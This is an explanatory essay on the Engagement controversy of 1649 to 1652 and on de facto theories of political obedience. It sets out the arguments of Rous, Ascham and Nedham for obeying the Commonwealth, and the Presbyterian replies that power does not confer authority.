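# Protection and obedience: the Engagement controversy, Hobbes and de facto theories of authority

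## England in 1649: a new government asks for a promise of loyalty

The Engagement controversy was a debate in England between 1649 and 1652 about whether people owed loyalty to a government that had taken power by force. That government was the Commonwealth of England, the republic that followed the execution of King Charles I. Its leaders asked their subjects to take the Engagement, a promise to be true and faithful to the Commonwealth.

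Writers on both sides published hundreds of pamphlets. Some of those who favoured signing granted, at least for the sake of discussion, that the new rulers might have no right to rule, but argued that subjects should still obey them because they controlled the country and kept its people safe. Historians call this a de facto theory, from the Latin for "in fact", because it bases the duty to obey on who actually rules rather than on who has the right to rule. Thomas Hobbes gave the idea its most systematic form in *Leviathan* in 1651. It came back after the revolution of 1688 and again in the twentieth century.

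### From the purge to the republic

Charles and his Parliament had gone to war in 1642. Parliament won, royalists rose again in 1648 and lost again, and by that autumn the king was a prisoner on the Isle of Wight, where Parliament's commissioners were negotiating a peace treaty with him. The New Model Army, which had fought the war for Parliament, wanted a trial instead. *No deal* (Larminie, 2018) covers the three weeks in which these aims conflicted. On 20 November the army presented Parliament with a Remonstrance, demanding that the king "be speedily brought to justice" and that the sitting Parliament come to an end. MPs continued to debate the treaty, and on 5 December, after a sitting that had begun the day before, they voted that the king's answers were sufficient grounds to proceed to a settlement. The next day Colonel Thomas Pride stood on the stairs to the House of Commons with a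 list of the treaty's supporters and decided who could go in.

Pride's soldiers arrested 45 members. The number of others they kept out is less certain, because the army's own list is lost and the surviving ones come from writers who hated the army. UK Parliament's *Pride's Purge* gives a further 186 excluded and another 86 who left in protest, leaving a "Rump" of barely 200. A newer count, *Members excluded at Pride's Purge, December 1648* (2023), puts the imprisoned and excluded together at 209, compared with an older total of 231. Edmund Ludlow, an MP and colonel who supported the purge, explained many years later that he had taken "a good cause and a good sword to be a good authority". Starting in 1649, pamphleteers argued for three years over whether force could confer authority.

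The few peers still sitting in the House of Lords voted against trying the king, and the Rump set up a court without them on 6 January 1649. When the trial opened on 20 January, Charles asked by what power the court was proceeding, according to an account on the website Pepys Diary. He was executed ten days later. According to the editor's introduction to Liberty Fund's *A Declaration of Parliament*, the Commons resolved on 6 February that the House of Lords was "useless and dangerous", and on 7 February that the office of king was too. Acts of 17 and 19 March abolished the monarchy and then the Lords. Executive power went to a Council of State of some forty-one members.

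### The Engagement and its penalties

The councillors were the first the Rump asked for a promise, and many balked. On 19 February 1649 Oliver Cromwell reported that nineteen had signed, according to British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 6*. The Earl of Denbigh had refused, though he said that there was now "no other Power in England" than the House of Commons and that he would faithfully serve whatever government it set up. He objected that the text contained "some Particulars that look backward", which he could not with honour sign because he had acted otherwise when he sat in the Lords. Three more earls and the army's commander, Sir Thomas Fairfax, gave much the same answer.

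The version of 22 February met the objection. In the Constitution Society's text of the *Engagement taken by the members of the Council of State*, the councillor adheres to the present Parliament and promises to defend its plans for governing "for the future in way of a Republic". A man could sign that without approving of how the republic had come about, and the same was true of the later promise to the Commonwealth.

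In October the Rump required more people to sign the Engagement, starting with its own members. The entry for 12 October in British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 6* shows that it then ordered signatures from the army and navy, judges and practising lawyers, customs officers, town officials, gaolers, ministers entering a new parish, the fellows and graduates of Oxford and Cambridge, and even the scholars of Eton, Winchester and Westminster.

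The demand became general on 2 January 1650, when an act required every man aged eighteen or over to promise that he would "be true and faithful" to the Commonwealth in its new form, with neither a king nor a House of Lords (*An Act For Subscribing the Engagement*, 1911 edition, British History Online). The preamble said that a new war was likely unless the government took care, and that "those which receive benefit and protection from this present Government" ought to give some assurance that they would live quietly under it.

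The penalties fell on office-holders and on people who wanted to sue. Office-holders who had not signed by 20 February lost their posts and had to forfeit double whatever they went on to earn from them, half to the informer and half to a fund for wounded soldiers and sailors. British History Online's *An Act for giving a further time for subscribing the Engagement* (1911) moved their deadline to 20 March. Would-be plaintiffs who did not sign lost the protection of the courts. From 20 April 1650 a defendant could have a case stopped by pointing out that the plaintiff had not signed, and it stayed stopped until he did. Criminal prosecutions went ahead regardless, and merchants living overseas could still sue over ships and cargo. A man with no office and no lawsuit also had to sign, but the Act set no punishment if he did not.

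The Engagement lasted about four years. In November 1653, *An Act for Repealing of a Branch of a certain Act* (British History Online, 1911) removed the bar on lawsuits. Cromwell, by then Lord Protector, abolished the rest on 19 January 1654. In *An Ordinance for repealing of several Acts and Resolves of Parliament* (British History Online, 1911), he called such promises "burthens and snares to tender Consciences".

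### Earlier oaths and Romans 13

Signing was difficult for many of the men required to do it because they had already sworn other oaths. In *Usurpation, Obligation and Obedience in the Thought of the Engagement Controversy*, Burgess (1986) says that these earlier oaths were arguably the most widely and deeply discussed issue of the controversy, but that historians have treated them as peripheral, if they have discussed them at all.

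The oldest was the Oath of Allegiance of 1606. Perseus' *Pope Pavlvs the Fift, to the English Catholickes*, a letter forbidding Catholics to take the oath, contains its full wording. Those who took it acknowledged James I as lawful king, denied that the pope could depose him, and promised true allegiance to James and "his heires and successors". They also swore that neither the pope nor anyone else could absolve them from it. The *Oath of Allegiance, etc. Act 1609* required officers, clergy, lawyers and members of Parliament to take it. In 1649 the heir was Charles I's eldest son, who was claiming the throne.

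Parliament next drew up the Protestation, in May 1641, when it feared a Catholic plot against Church and state. Those who took it vowed to defend the Protestant religion, the powers of Parliament and the liberties of the subject, "according to the Duty of my Allegiance" to the king's person, honour and estate. They also promised not to abandon this vow out of hope or fear. British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 2* names the MPs who took it on the first day, including Oliver Cromwell and Francis Rous. Rous wrote in favour of submitting to the republic in 1649. In 1642 the Speaker of the Commons sent the Protestation out for all adult men to take.

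The Solemn League and Covenant of 1643 was Parliament's wartime alliance with the Scots, and British History Online's *An Ordinance, enjoyning the taking of the late Solemn League and Covenant* (1911) extended it across England and Wales in February 1644. It was mainly a religious pact to preserve the reformed Church of Scotland and root out Catholicism and bishops in England and Ireland. Its third article, in Constitution Society's *The Solemn League and Covenant*, added a duty to defend the rights of Parliament, as well as the king himself and his authority "in the preservation and defence of the true religion". People could dispute whether those last words made the promise conditional, so that it no longer protected a king who failed to defend true religion. The sixth article was harder to evade, because it ruled out both defection to the other side and "a detestable indifferency or neutrality".

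Parliament's official answer was to release everybody from allegiance to Charles's descendants. It did so on 17 March 1649 in *An Act for the abolishing the Kingly Office in England and Ireland* (British History Online, 1911), which added that nobody was discharged from the obedience he owed to the government "as it is now Declared". This could satisfy only those who already accepted the Rump. A man who thought a purged Commons had no right to make law would also deny its right to cancel his oath. If he had taken the Oath of Allegiance, he had sworn that no person could release him from it.

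Both sides also had to deal with Romans 13, in which St Paul tells every soul to be subject to the higher powers, because there is no power except from God and "the powers that be are ordained of God". Whoever resists them resists what God has ordained and will face judgement. Paul adds that rulers are a terror to bad conduct, not to good, and bear the sword as God's ministers. Christians should therefore submit for the sake of conscience as well as from fear, and should pay their taxes. Defenders of the Commonwealth could stress that Paul commands obedience to the powers that exist and says nothing about how they gained power. Opponents could answer that God ordains lawful authority, which a successful robber does not have.

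### Power, authority, title, legitimacy and obligation

The English word "power" in that passage can mean either strength or right, and much of the controversy depends on distinguishing the two. Suppose an armed company marches into a town, drives out the elected mayor and occupies the town hall. From then on, it patrols the streets, catches burglars and collects the taxes.

The company has power, which is the ability to make people comply. The mayor has title, which is the ground on which a ruler claims a right to rule. The mayor's title comes from election, but title can also come from inheritance or consent. A ruler with title rules de jure, "by right", and someone who takes ruling power without it is a usurper. Authority is a right to command that places people under a duty. The company has authority only if its demand for taxes gives the residents a duty to pay, beyond the prudential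 reason they have to pay armed men. Legitimacy is the moral permissibility of ruling by force, though some writers also include in it a right to be obeyed. In the narrower sense, the company may act legitimately when it locks up a burglar, because somebody has to, and still have no right to anyone's obedience. Political obligation is a resident's moral duty to obey or support a particular government because it is the resident's own government.

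A resident can have many reasons to do as the company says without having a duty to obey it. She may be frightened, she may think burglary is wrong whether or not the company forbids it, or she may pay the tax because the money keeps the hospital open.

### The protection argument

In its barest form the case for submitting to the Commonwealth runs as follows.

1. The Commonwealth in fact protects its subjects: it keeps order, defends the country and runs the courts.
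2. People owe obedience to whoever in fact protects them, whatever that protector's title.
3. Therefore the Commonwealth's subjects owe it obedience.

The first premise is a matter of fact, and a royalist could grant it. The second is a moral claim, and the conclusion does not follow without it. A woman who puts out a fire in her neighbour's house has protected him and perhaps saved his life. He owes her thanks, and maybe help if her own house catches fire, but she does not acquire a right to tell him whom to marry or what to plant. So a defender of the argument must explain why protection by a government should create a duty to obey, when protection by a neighbour creates at most a duty of gratitude.

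In the Declaration of March 1649, reprinted by Liberty Fund, Parliament said that the people had first chosen kings for their own protection, that Charles had made war on those he was bound to protect, and that his family had forfeited the crown. This is an argument about how a ruler loses title, and it does not supply the missing reason. Even if a ruler's failure to protect his subjects ends their duty to him, it does not follow that they owe that duty to whoever protects them next.

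Five candidates for the connecting premise were in circulation, and the official documents already contain traces of each. One is providence, the belief that God raises rulers up and pulls them down, so that whoever holds power holds it by divine appointment. In its Declaration, Parliament credited its victories to "the visible hand of God". On this view, protection matters mostly as a sign that God has settled the question. The difficulty is that, in the same theology, God also permits robberies to succeed.

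Another possible reason to obey is necessity. Denbigh had observed that England contained no other power to serve, and people cannot live for long without any government. That may well excuse a man who complies, but the argument needs the stronger claim that a man who refuses is at fault.

Consent would create a duty of the right strength, because people can bind themselves to obey. Anyone who signed the Engagement had consented on paper, and a writer could argue that anyone who accepted protection had consented silently. Hobbes would emphasize submission in return for safety. But if consent creates the duty, protection is only the motive for agreeing, and it is unclear how far an agreement binds people who would otherwise lose their posts or their access to the courts.

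The preamble to the Act of January 1650 appeals to reciprocity, the idea that those who receive benefit and protection should give something back. This is probably the most natural reading of the protection argument, but the case of the burning house raises a problem for it. Anyone who defends it has to explain why the return should be obedience, and why a person should owe it for a benefit he never asked for and could not refuse.

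The same preamble warned of a new war, which suggests the last candidate, avoiding anarchy. If everyone withheld obedience until it was settled who had the right to rule, the fighting would never stop, so everyone should obey whoever is able to keep the peace. On this view the duty rests on the harm that disobedience would do, and the protector's past conduct is irrelevant. The reasoning is awkward here, because it implies that Colonel Pride should have left Parliament alone in early December 1648 and that, a few months later, the men he had shut out should have obeyed the government his soldiers had made possible.

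## The arguments for obeying an unlawful government, 1649 to 1650

Parliament's Declaration of March 1649 defended the new government as lawful. On 25 April a pamphlet appeared for readers whom the Declaration had not persuaded. Rous, in *The Lawfulnesse of Obeying the Present Government*, undertook to show that people could lawfully obey the Commonwealth even if they believed that the change of government had been unlawful. Francis Rous was an MP of about seventy and a prolific religious writer. He had belonged to the Presbyterians, the party in Parliament that wanted a treaty with the king, and had gone over to the army's allies shortly before the execution. (The pamphlet's modern editor is not certain that he wrote it.)

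Because Rous conceded that the new government might be unlawful, royalists could not answer him simply by showing that the purge was illegal. They also had to explain why they would not obey. Three replies came out within weeks. Other writers defended submission on different grounds. Anthony Ascham, who had begun before Rous, appealed to self-preservation. Marchamont Nedham, writing in 1650, rejected Rous's concession and argued that the Commonwealth's victory had given it a title as good as any king's.

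### Rous: somebody has to govern

Rous started from Romans 13. He argued that Paul must have had actual rulers in mind, not authority in the abstract, because Paul goes on to say that "rulers are not a terrour to good workes". The letter dates from the reign of Claudius or Nero, and both owed their position to soldiers. When Caligula died, the Roman Senate meant to restore the republic, but a soldier found Claudius hiding behind a door hanging and hailed him as emperor. The other soldiers took up the cry, and the Senate lost its chance. Soldiers also backed Nero, although Claudius had a son of his own, Britannicus, whom Nero's mother kept out of the way. If Paul told Christians to obey men like these for the sake of conscience, then God can ordain a power that soldiers have set up. The parallel with Colonel Pride was obvious to readers in April 1649.

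The parallel is weaker than Rous made it look. By his own account, the Senate consented to Nero after the soldiers had acclaimed him, and the provinces did not object. A critic could therefore say that the emperors of Paul's time had won acceptance, which the Rump had not yet done.

Rous next argued from English history that no three monarchs in a row since the Norman Conquest had come to the throne by true hereditary succession. The first five all lacked that title. William I took the crown by force, his two sons reigned while an elder brother was alive, and Stephen reigned while his predecessor's daughter Matilda was alive, as did her son Henry II, whose claim came through her. Rous dwelt longest on Henry VII, whose soldiers crowned him on the battlefield in 1485. Henry then used the power he had won to call a Parliament, which settled the crown on him and his heirs. He was descended from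 an illegitimate line that Parliament had expressly barred from the throne, and he gained the support of his wife's better claim only after he was already king. Yet the English had obeyed him, and lawyers in 1649 still pleaded and judged by his statutes.

Royalists who held that the commands of a ruler without title never bind had to explain why Henry VII's laws did. They could answer that a statute can go on binding because later kings and parliaments kept it, even if the man who first made it had no right to. Rous had shown only that the English had a long habit of obeying usurpers. He took this habit for the voice of the nation, and concluded that people whose title is unlawful "yet being possest of authority may lawfully be obeyed".

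Rous also cited theologians. One of them, a firm believer in hereditary monarchy, allowed subjects to seek justice from a usurper and held that they must obey his commands if these were lawful and just. The Calvinist David Pareus distinguished power, which comes from God, from the way it is acquired, which may be wicked. For a third writer, the only question was whether a man had power, and if he did, "without all exception thou must yield thyselfe up to him". Rous presented all three as agreeing, but the first theologian's doctrine allows a subject to refuse an unjust order and the third's does not.

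Rous also argued that the common people, who make up most of the nation, "cannot judge of Titles" but can see for themselves who is governing. Even learned men had failed to notice how rarely the crown had descended in order. Most people would therefore have no means of carrying out a duty to obey only the rightful ruler. This is a good argument, and it does not depend on Romans 13. It works best in a dynastic dispute like the Wars of the Roses, the fifteenth-century struggle between two branches of the royal family. It was less convincing in 1649, because everybody knew who Charles's eldest son was.

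### The ship without a master

Rous argued mainly from the consequences of disobedience. Once someone has taken supreme power and shut everybody else out of authority, he reasoned, either people obey him or all government collapses. Confusion is worse than being ruled by a man with no right to rule, so he concluded that people should obey. Rous imagined a master's mate who had thrown the master of a ship overboard and would let nobody else steer. If the sailors refuse to obey the mate when he is "commanding aright for the safe guiding of the Ship", the ship will sink and they will drown.

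The sailors certainly ought to trim the sails when the mate tells them to, but only because the sea is dangerous. They would have just as good a reason to follow the same order from a passenger who knew the coast. They do not have to call the mate their master, lie for him in port, or help him throw the boatswain overboard as he threw the master. Once the ship reaches harbour, the danger no longer gives them a reason to obey, and a court can hang him. The example therefore supports obeying useful orders while the danger lasts, but it does not show that the mate has any title to the ship.

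After Cromwell's army invaded Scotland, the Presbyterian minister Samuel Rutherford and his party in the Scottish Church had to decide whether to cooperate with it. According to Reformed Books Online's *On the Ethics of being under Usurped Powers*, an annotated bibliography of the controversy, Rutherford compared their position to that of people on a hijacked ship who help the hijacker navigate so that everyone survives. His party gave Cromwell limited obedience on those terms, but kept telling him to his face that he was in the wrong.

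Rous's version also leaves out the rival claimant. His master has drowned and only the mate can command, but in 1649 the heir was alive and had armed supporters. A closer comparison would put the master's son in a boat alongside, calling for a rope. Either man could then take command, so the danger of shipwreck would give the sailors no reason to choose one over the other. The danger of a fight on deck might give them a reason, but that danger comes partly from the mate, who could end it by standing aside.

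Some of Rous's opponents proposed to obey the new government only once it was settled. He replied that they wanted "an unsetlement first, and a setlement after", as if disorder could produce order. He argued that Paul had told Christians to obey the existing powers, and that the English had obeyed their usurping kings at once. In any case, Rous thought a government was settled as soon as people could get justice if they wanted it and could live a peaceable and godly life. The Commonwealth could claim to have met this low standard within weeks of the king's death.

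Rous treated the oaths more carefully than his reputation for plain pragmatism would suggest. He thought it disrespectful to compare the Covenant to an almanac, good for one year, as some people had. He held that its religious clauses were binding for life on those who had sworn them. The promise to preserve the king's person had lapsed, he argued, only because nobody could keep it any longer, "for to impossible things there is no obligation". He then asked whether any clause, taken in its ordinary sense, forbade people to obey the present government when they could have no other.

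The Oath of Allegiance was the obvious candidate, because the men who took it had sworn loyalty to the king, "his heires and successors". Rous argued that a successor is whoever actually follows in government, so an heir who does not succeed has no claim under the oath. Any ordinary man, he said, would name William Rufus as the successor of William the Conqueror and Henry VII as the successor of Richard III, though neither was the heir. The argument is ingenious, but it defeats Parliament's purpose in imposing the oath. The men who swore in 1606 were denying that the pope could depose their king. On Rous's reading, if the pope's allies had driven James out and put a Catholic prince on the throne, the oath would have bound Englishmen to that prince as James's successor.

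His last argument was aimed at fellow Presbyterians. He said that Charles II was now in the same position as Charles I had been, and asked why they invoked the oath for the son when it had been "asleep and silent" while they fought the father. This was a fair question for men who had fought for Parliament, but a royalist who had been loyal throughout could ignore it.

Stripped of the history, Rous's argument has this form.

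1. If people do not obey some supreme power, the result is confusion, which is worse for everyone than rule by someone without title.
2. The present government has excluded every rival, so it is the only supreme power that people can obey.
3. Therefore they should obey it, whatever its title.

Rous's argument rests on the need to avoid anarchy, to which Romans 13 adds God's command. Protection matters only because a government that keeps order prevents confusion. The argument does not depend on gratitude or consent. Rous promised to show that people *may* lawfully obey, which would clear the conscience of a man already inclined to do so, but the Commonwealth also needed to show that refusing was wrong. Only the argument from confusion could show this, and it would do so most clearly if so many people refused that the government might fall.

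### Ascham: necessity and possession

Anthony Ascham had approached the problem from the point of view of someone living through a civil war. Parliament's guardian for the king's captured children had appointed Ascham, a Cambridge scholar, as a tutor to the future James II. Nordio (2024), in *Anthony Ascham*, dates Ascham's *Discourse* on what is lawful during "the confusions and revolutions of government" to July 1648, in the middle of the second civil war. Ascham added nine chapters in 1649. The Commonwealth then sent him to Spain as its envoy, and English exiles stabbed him to death in Madrid in June 1650.

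In the 1649 edition of *Of the confusions and revolutions of governments*, Ascham told readers that the work had come out long before the government changed, so he could not have written it to suit the change. He was writing for ordinary people, "the Anvill on which all sorts of Hammers discharge themselves", who he said seldom start wars or know why others start them. His historical example was the Wars of the Roses, when the same people swore allegiance to Henry VI and then to Edward IV, and then had to submit to Henry again and to Edward again. He complained that nobody had ever told such people what they might lawfully do.

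Ascham prepared his case with a long discussion of property. He argued that the first people to divide up the earth could not have meant to let one another starve, so in extreme need the old right to use things in common revives. If food runs short on a ship, everyone can be made to share his private stores. When the sea breaks in, people may dig up the nearest field to build a bank without the owner's permission. He also cited David, who in the Bible ate the bread set aside for God. Ascham concluded that the right to preserve oneself ranks above the "rights, privileges and obligations" that others claim over us. One of his section headings refers to each man's "Soveraigne Allegiance to himselfe".

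Ascham next argued that a subject does not need to know who is in the right. Titles to rule are always doubtful, because rulers conceal how their power began and historians flatter or fear them. Long possession does not settle the matter either, since church lawyers held that time makes a wrong worse. It is even harder to establish who provoked a war, and a whole kingdom could be laid waste before anyone knew for certain whose cause was just. A subject should therefore ask only whether the invading party "have us and the meanes of our subsistence in his possession". Ascham made an exception for anyone who helps to start a war, who must be sure of the cause because he is helping to bring its miseries on others.

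He said that princes themselves behaved in this way, and gave the example of Henry IV of France. Henry had received ambassadors from the Dutch, who were in revolt against Spain, and the king of Spain complained to the pope that Henry was treating rebels as a state. Cardinal d'Ossat, Henry's agent in Rome, answered that a prince receiving an ambassador asks whether the sender holds power in the place the ambassador comes from. No prince enquires into the sender's title, he said, because examining titles would be an endless task.

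Ascham's book centres on four questions about what a man may do for a party he believes to be unjust. The first is whether he may pay it taxes. People had gone to prison rather than pay, because they feared their money would be used to kill innocent men or even their own lawful ruler. Ascham thought this fear was mistaken wherever the unjust party was in full control. He distinguished between what a ruler can have only if people give it and what he can take regardless. A traveller who hands his purse to a gang of robbers has not made them a gift. The taxpayer in an occupied country is in the same position, so he is not responsible for how the occupier spends the money.

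Ascham's argument for paying an occupier depends on the occupier having full control. If the occupier could not reach a man or his goods, and the man had no good reason to fear that this would soon change, payment was voluntary and Ascham found no excuse for it. People on the frontier between two armies were a harder case. Neither side held them securely, but either could destroy them, so Ascham allowed them to pay both, even though they could owe true allegiance to only one. If the lawful ruler forbade his subjects to pay, Ascham replied that the order was self-defeating, because the enemy would take everything from people who refused but only a part from those who submitted. He thought it reasonable to presume that a just ruler would not want his people ruined for nothing.

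The second question is whether a man may serve the unjust party in person. Ascham answered that he generally may not. He argued that an occupier can take a man's property without his help but cannot use his person unless he acts, because "our persons are our selves". The occupier's full possession of the country therefore excuses a man for paying taxes but not for serving as a soldier. Ascham allowed two exceptions. A man could serve in an action that did not concern the lawful ruler, for instance if the Turks invaded and threatened everyone. He could also take up arms when the fighting reached his own district and the unjust party summoned him, provided that he fought to save his life and livelihood, had tried every other way of saving them, and had no aggressive purpose.

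The second exception is very hard to reconcile with the rule. Ascham saw that it could mean killing men who were fighting in good faith for the right side. He answered that we may defend ourselves against a person who attacks us by mistake, just as we may against an escaped mad animal. But the lawful ruler's soldiers are in the district to recover it, and a man who joins the usurper's ranks gives them a reason to attack him. It is hard to see how he could fire on them without helping the usurper.

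The third question is whether a man who has sworn loyalty to one party may swear it to the other. Ascham argued that public oaths carry an unstated condition that they bind only while the ruler keeps possession. For example, the king of England had sworn a league with the king of Spain, who then also ruled Portugal. After Portugal broke away, the English king received ambassadors from its new ruler, and nobody in England or Spain accused him of breaking his oath. Following the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, Ascham said that such agreements are with places, not persons. He thought that if solemn oaths between kings carry this condition, a subject's oath to a king can carry it too.

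The royalist theologian Robert Sanderson, a hostile reader, thought the principle went further. In a letter that Reformed Books Online reprints, he summarized it as the view that no imposed oath binds a man further than he meant to bind himself, and that nobody can be presumed to have meant to endanger his own safety. Whether or not this is fair to Ascham, Sanderson identifies the weak point. A king who makes a league with another for trade or defence can no longer deliver his side of the bargain in a province he has lost. But Parliament imposed the Oath of Allegiance to bind subjects when someone challenged the king, so an oath that lapses if the challenger wins does not protect him in the situation it was made for.

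The last question is whether a man may give himself up in "finall allegiance" to an unjust party that has won the war. Everything in Ascham's account of possession suggests that he may, since the victor holds the whole country, the subject cannot flee with all his goods, and the old ruler can no longer protect him or use his help. Ascham observed that the bravest troops, who have sworn to die for their commander, ask for quarter when they can no longer defend themselves, and that the commander does not blame them. This is true, but it supports surrender better than allegiance. A soldier who has asked for quarter gives up his weapons but does not promise to be true and faithful to his captors, and he can be exchanged and fight again.

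Ascham's connecting premise is necessity, which he grounded in a right of self-preservation that comes before other obligations. It explains why an ordinary person is not to blame for submitting, without requiring him to admire the conqueror or see the hand of God in the conquest. As support for a government, the premise has two defects. First, a person may decline to use his right to save himself, so a man who prefers prison to paying does no wrong to the party he defies. Second, the permission to submit applies to whichever side takes control. If Charles II had landed and taken Kent, Ascham's principles would have allowed every man there to pay him taxes immediately.

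In the dispute that followed, Ascham gave up some of this caution. Replying to Sanderson in 1650, according to Reformed Books Online, he said the issue was whether subjects should consider what a ruler commands before considering what sort of person commands it. His example was the work of a judge or justice of the peace under a commission "derived from any governor whatever". This goes further than handing over a purse, because a judge acts in the government's name and may sentence people to death.

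*The bounds & bonds of publique obedience*, a longer defence of submission from 1649, may be by either Rous or Ascham. The Oxford Text Archive's record follows a standard dictionary of anonymous works and attributes it to Rous, while Reformed Books Online considers Ascham more likely. The tract answers several of Rous's critics and, on its title page, defends obedience to a government "supposed unlawfull, but commanding lawfull things". Both men could have accepted that wording, since it leaves the government's right to rule undecided and limits obedience to orders that are innocent in themselves.

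### Nedham: the sword as the source of title

Marchamont Nedham argued for obedience without conceding that the government was unlawful. He was the most gifted journalist of the period and the least constant in his political loyalties. He had written for Parliament during the first civil war and then edited a royalist newsbook from 1647 to 1649, until the Commonwealth imprisoned him. *Marchamont Nedham and Mystery of State* (Foxley, 2013) repeats another historian's description of his next book, published in May 1650, as a job application to the new regime.

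Nedham's *The case of the Common-wealth of England stated* made the power of the sword, as Foxley puts it, "the only title to government". Like Rous, Nedham drew much of his evidence from the long record of rulers who had won their thrones by force. But while Rous had concluded from Henry VII's career that people may obey a king who has no title, Nedham concluded that Henry's victory gave him one, and that nobody had ever had a title of any other kind. By this reasoning, the Commonwealth's own victory made it a lawful government in the same sense as any monarchy, and people owed it what they had owed the king.

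His connecting premise is that conquest gives a right to rule, and a right to rule brings a duty to obey. This argument is simpler than Rous's or Ascham's, and it yields a duty where Ascham's could yield only a permission. But it depends on the claim that victory gives a right, which history cannot establish. Even if every government on record began in violence, it could be that violence confers title, but it could equally be that no government has ever had title, or that governments acquire it later, as people come to accept them.

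Nedham also took his historical examples largely from other people's books. Foxley traced the marginal references in Nedham's writings of 1649 and 1650 and found that he had taken whole strings of classical and modern citations from Latin handbooks by German writers, often without naming them. Contemporaries used such handbooks routinely, and a borrowed example can still be true. But some of the citations that look like independent evidence came from a single compiler.

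Nedham's argument also created a problem for his employers, the Rump. If the sword is the only title to rule, nobody who holds power can be a usurper. The Rump could say that Charles II had been beaten, but not that he would be doing wrong if he came back with a larger army and won, because victory would give him the same title it had given them. Rous's argument let people go on believing that a government in control could be unlawful, which Nedham's ruled out.

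The January Act had asked for loyalty in return for protection. Nedham also argued the reverse, that people who refuse to submit to a government justly lose its protection. By the time his book appeared, the Commonwealth was already applying this principle to plaintiffs who had not signed the Engagement.

The argument that a man who refuses allegiance cannot complain when he loses protection is fair enough as an account of a bargain. But this government had overthrown the one he used to obey, and then told him to pledge allegiance or lose the means of recovering his debts. The argument also has a logical problem. If protection is the reason for obedience, then a man whom the government has stopped protecting no longer has that reason to obey. The government may still be able to punish him, but it will be treating him as an enemy and not as a disobedient subject. Hobbes would have to deal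 with the same difficulty in *Leviathan* in 1651.

Nedham argued from consequences as well as duty. In the second part of the book he addressed four parties hostile to the Commonwealth: the royalists, the Scots, the Presbyterians and the Levellers, a radical movement that wanted a far more widely elected Parliament. He tried to show each party that its plans were unlikely to succeed and would greatly harm the nation if they did. Foxley describes this as an analysis of each group's "interest", a term then coming into fashion for what a party or state stands to gain or lose. Against the Levellers, he collected examples of the evils of extreme democracy, most of them lifted from one of his German handbooks.

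These appeals could persuade a reader who thought the theory of the sword monstrous. A Presbyterian might stay quiet because he accepted that a Stuart restored by force would take revenge on Presbyterians first. He would then have a motive to obey but no duty to, and he would be free to change his mind when the odds changed. Nedham's closing discourse on the superiority of a "free-state" to kingly government also offered a reason different from the theory of the sword. If the sword gives title to every form of government alike, the merits of republics have no bearing on whether people must obey one, though they may well affect how willingly people obey.

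A second edition followed in the same year. Its title page announced "additions" from Salmasius's *Defensio Regia* and Hobbes's *De Corpore Politico*, and these extracts fill the last nine pages. Salmasius was a French scholar who had written his book to defend Charles I, and Hobbes was living in Paris among the royalist exiles. The Hobbes extracts came from a treatise he had finished in 1640, before the war began, in which he derived subjection from the security that people hope to gain by it. Such authors were more useful to Nedham than allies because nobody could accuse them of having shaped their principles to please the Rump.

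### Obeying a usurper and granting him title

People may obey a government because it holds power or because holding power has made it lawful. In daily life they act the same way in either case, paying the same taxes to the same constable, but their duties differ when the old ruler comes back. Take again the armed company that has driven out the mayor and runs the town. A resident who obeys the company only to avoid disorder can still regard the mayor as the lawful authority. If he returns and can take over without bloodshed, she has no reason to stand in his way. A resident who grants that the company now has title to rule must regard the returning mayor as the intruder, and may have to help keep him out.

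The Engagement forced people to consider which of these positions they held. A group of ministers, including Edward Reynolds, explained theirs to the government in their *Humble Proposals*, which Reformed Books Online reprints. They were ready to live peaceably and to submit in lawful things to "the powers which are in actual possession", and to do so "without disputing the right or title" of those powers. This was very nearly Rous's position. However, they would not sign, because they thought a signature would imply approval of the present establishment as the work of a full and free authority and would oblige them to support it actively. By the same reasoning, they thought, they would have to sign for any later power that overthrew it.

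John Dury, a minister who had taken the government's side, answered them in *Just Re-Proposals to Humble Proposals* (1650), one of several tracts in which he urged people to take the Engagement. His case went beyond the duty of living quietly under whoever ruled. According to its full title, given in Reformed Books Online, *Conscience Eased* (1651) set out to show how far the Oath of Allegiance and the Covenant still bound anyone, and how far the lesser officers of a free people have a right to judge what their king does. The second topic concerns whether Parliament had been entitled to act against Charles, which Dury would not have needed to raise if he thought possession of power settled everything. He evidently thought that a man with scruples about signing would want to hear that the change of government had been right, as well as that it had happened.

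In March 1651, by the modern calendar, a Devon minister named Richard Saunders preached on Romans 13 before the assize judges at Exeter. He published the sermon later that year as *Plenary possession makes a lawfull power*. The judges held their commissions from the Commonwealth and were about to try capital cases, so it mattered in practice whether that government was lawful. Saunders told them that some people took "powers" in Paul's text to mean only lawful powers. He called this a new idea, "formed on purpose to take off the edge of this Scripture". He argued that Paul had not discussed whether the rulers of his time were lawful or usurped, "though there was room enough for such a dispute", but had told Christians to submit for the sake of the civil order that God had fixed in the world for the common good.

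If that reading of Paul is right, it supports Rous, who had said that subjects should obey without enquiring into a ruler's title, but it does not support the words on Saunders's title page. If Paul declined to discuss whether the emperors were usurpers, he cannot have been teaching that possession of power had made their rule lawful. To conclude from the duty of submission that a government was lawful, Saunders needed a further premise, such as Nedham's claim that force confers title, or the claim that God approves of every ruler he allows to succeed.

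## The replies: why power is not authority, 1649 to 1652

When Saunders told the Exeter judges that full possession makes a power lawful, opponents of the Commonwealth had been denying it for nearly two years. An anonymous Presbyterian replied to Rous in an early pamphlet, *The Grand Case of Conscience Stated* (1649). The writer had sided with Parliament against Charles I, so he could not hold that subjects must submit to whatever a ruler does. He argued that Rous had misread Romans 13.

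### The office and the man

Rous had said that Paul must have meant actual rulers. His critic answered that Paul commands obedience to an office, and to a man only so far as he holds that office under his country's constitution. Paul names no form of government, so a Christian in a republic must obey its magistrates just as one in a monarchy must obey the king. But each country's constitution determines who the "higher powers" are, and a man does not become one of them by overpowering the rest. Giving way to force one cannot resist is not the obedience Paul commands.

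This reading also explained why the author had not submitted to the king. He believed that the constitution gave the two Houses of Parliament a large enough share in supreme authority to defend the people against a king who broke the law. He said he would have submitted if he had thought that the king alone was the higher power. For the same reason, he now refused to submit to the Rump, a remnant of one House that had abolished the other.

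He illustrated the point with Paul's instruction that wives should submit to their husbands. Suppose a stranger imprisons or kills a woman's husband, declares himself her husband, and demands that she submit. He may overpower her, but she would sin by accepting him as her husband. The author doubted that Rous, especially if married, would preach obedience in such a case.

The example shows that force cannot put someone in an office. But it leaves out Rous's main argument, because he thought a country could not survive without a government, while a woman can live without a husband. To include it, we would have to imagine robbers attacking the house and only the stranger being able to organise its defence. The woman would then have good reason to bar the door when he tells her to, but she would still not be married to him.

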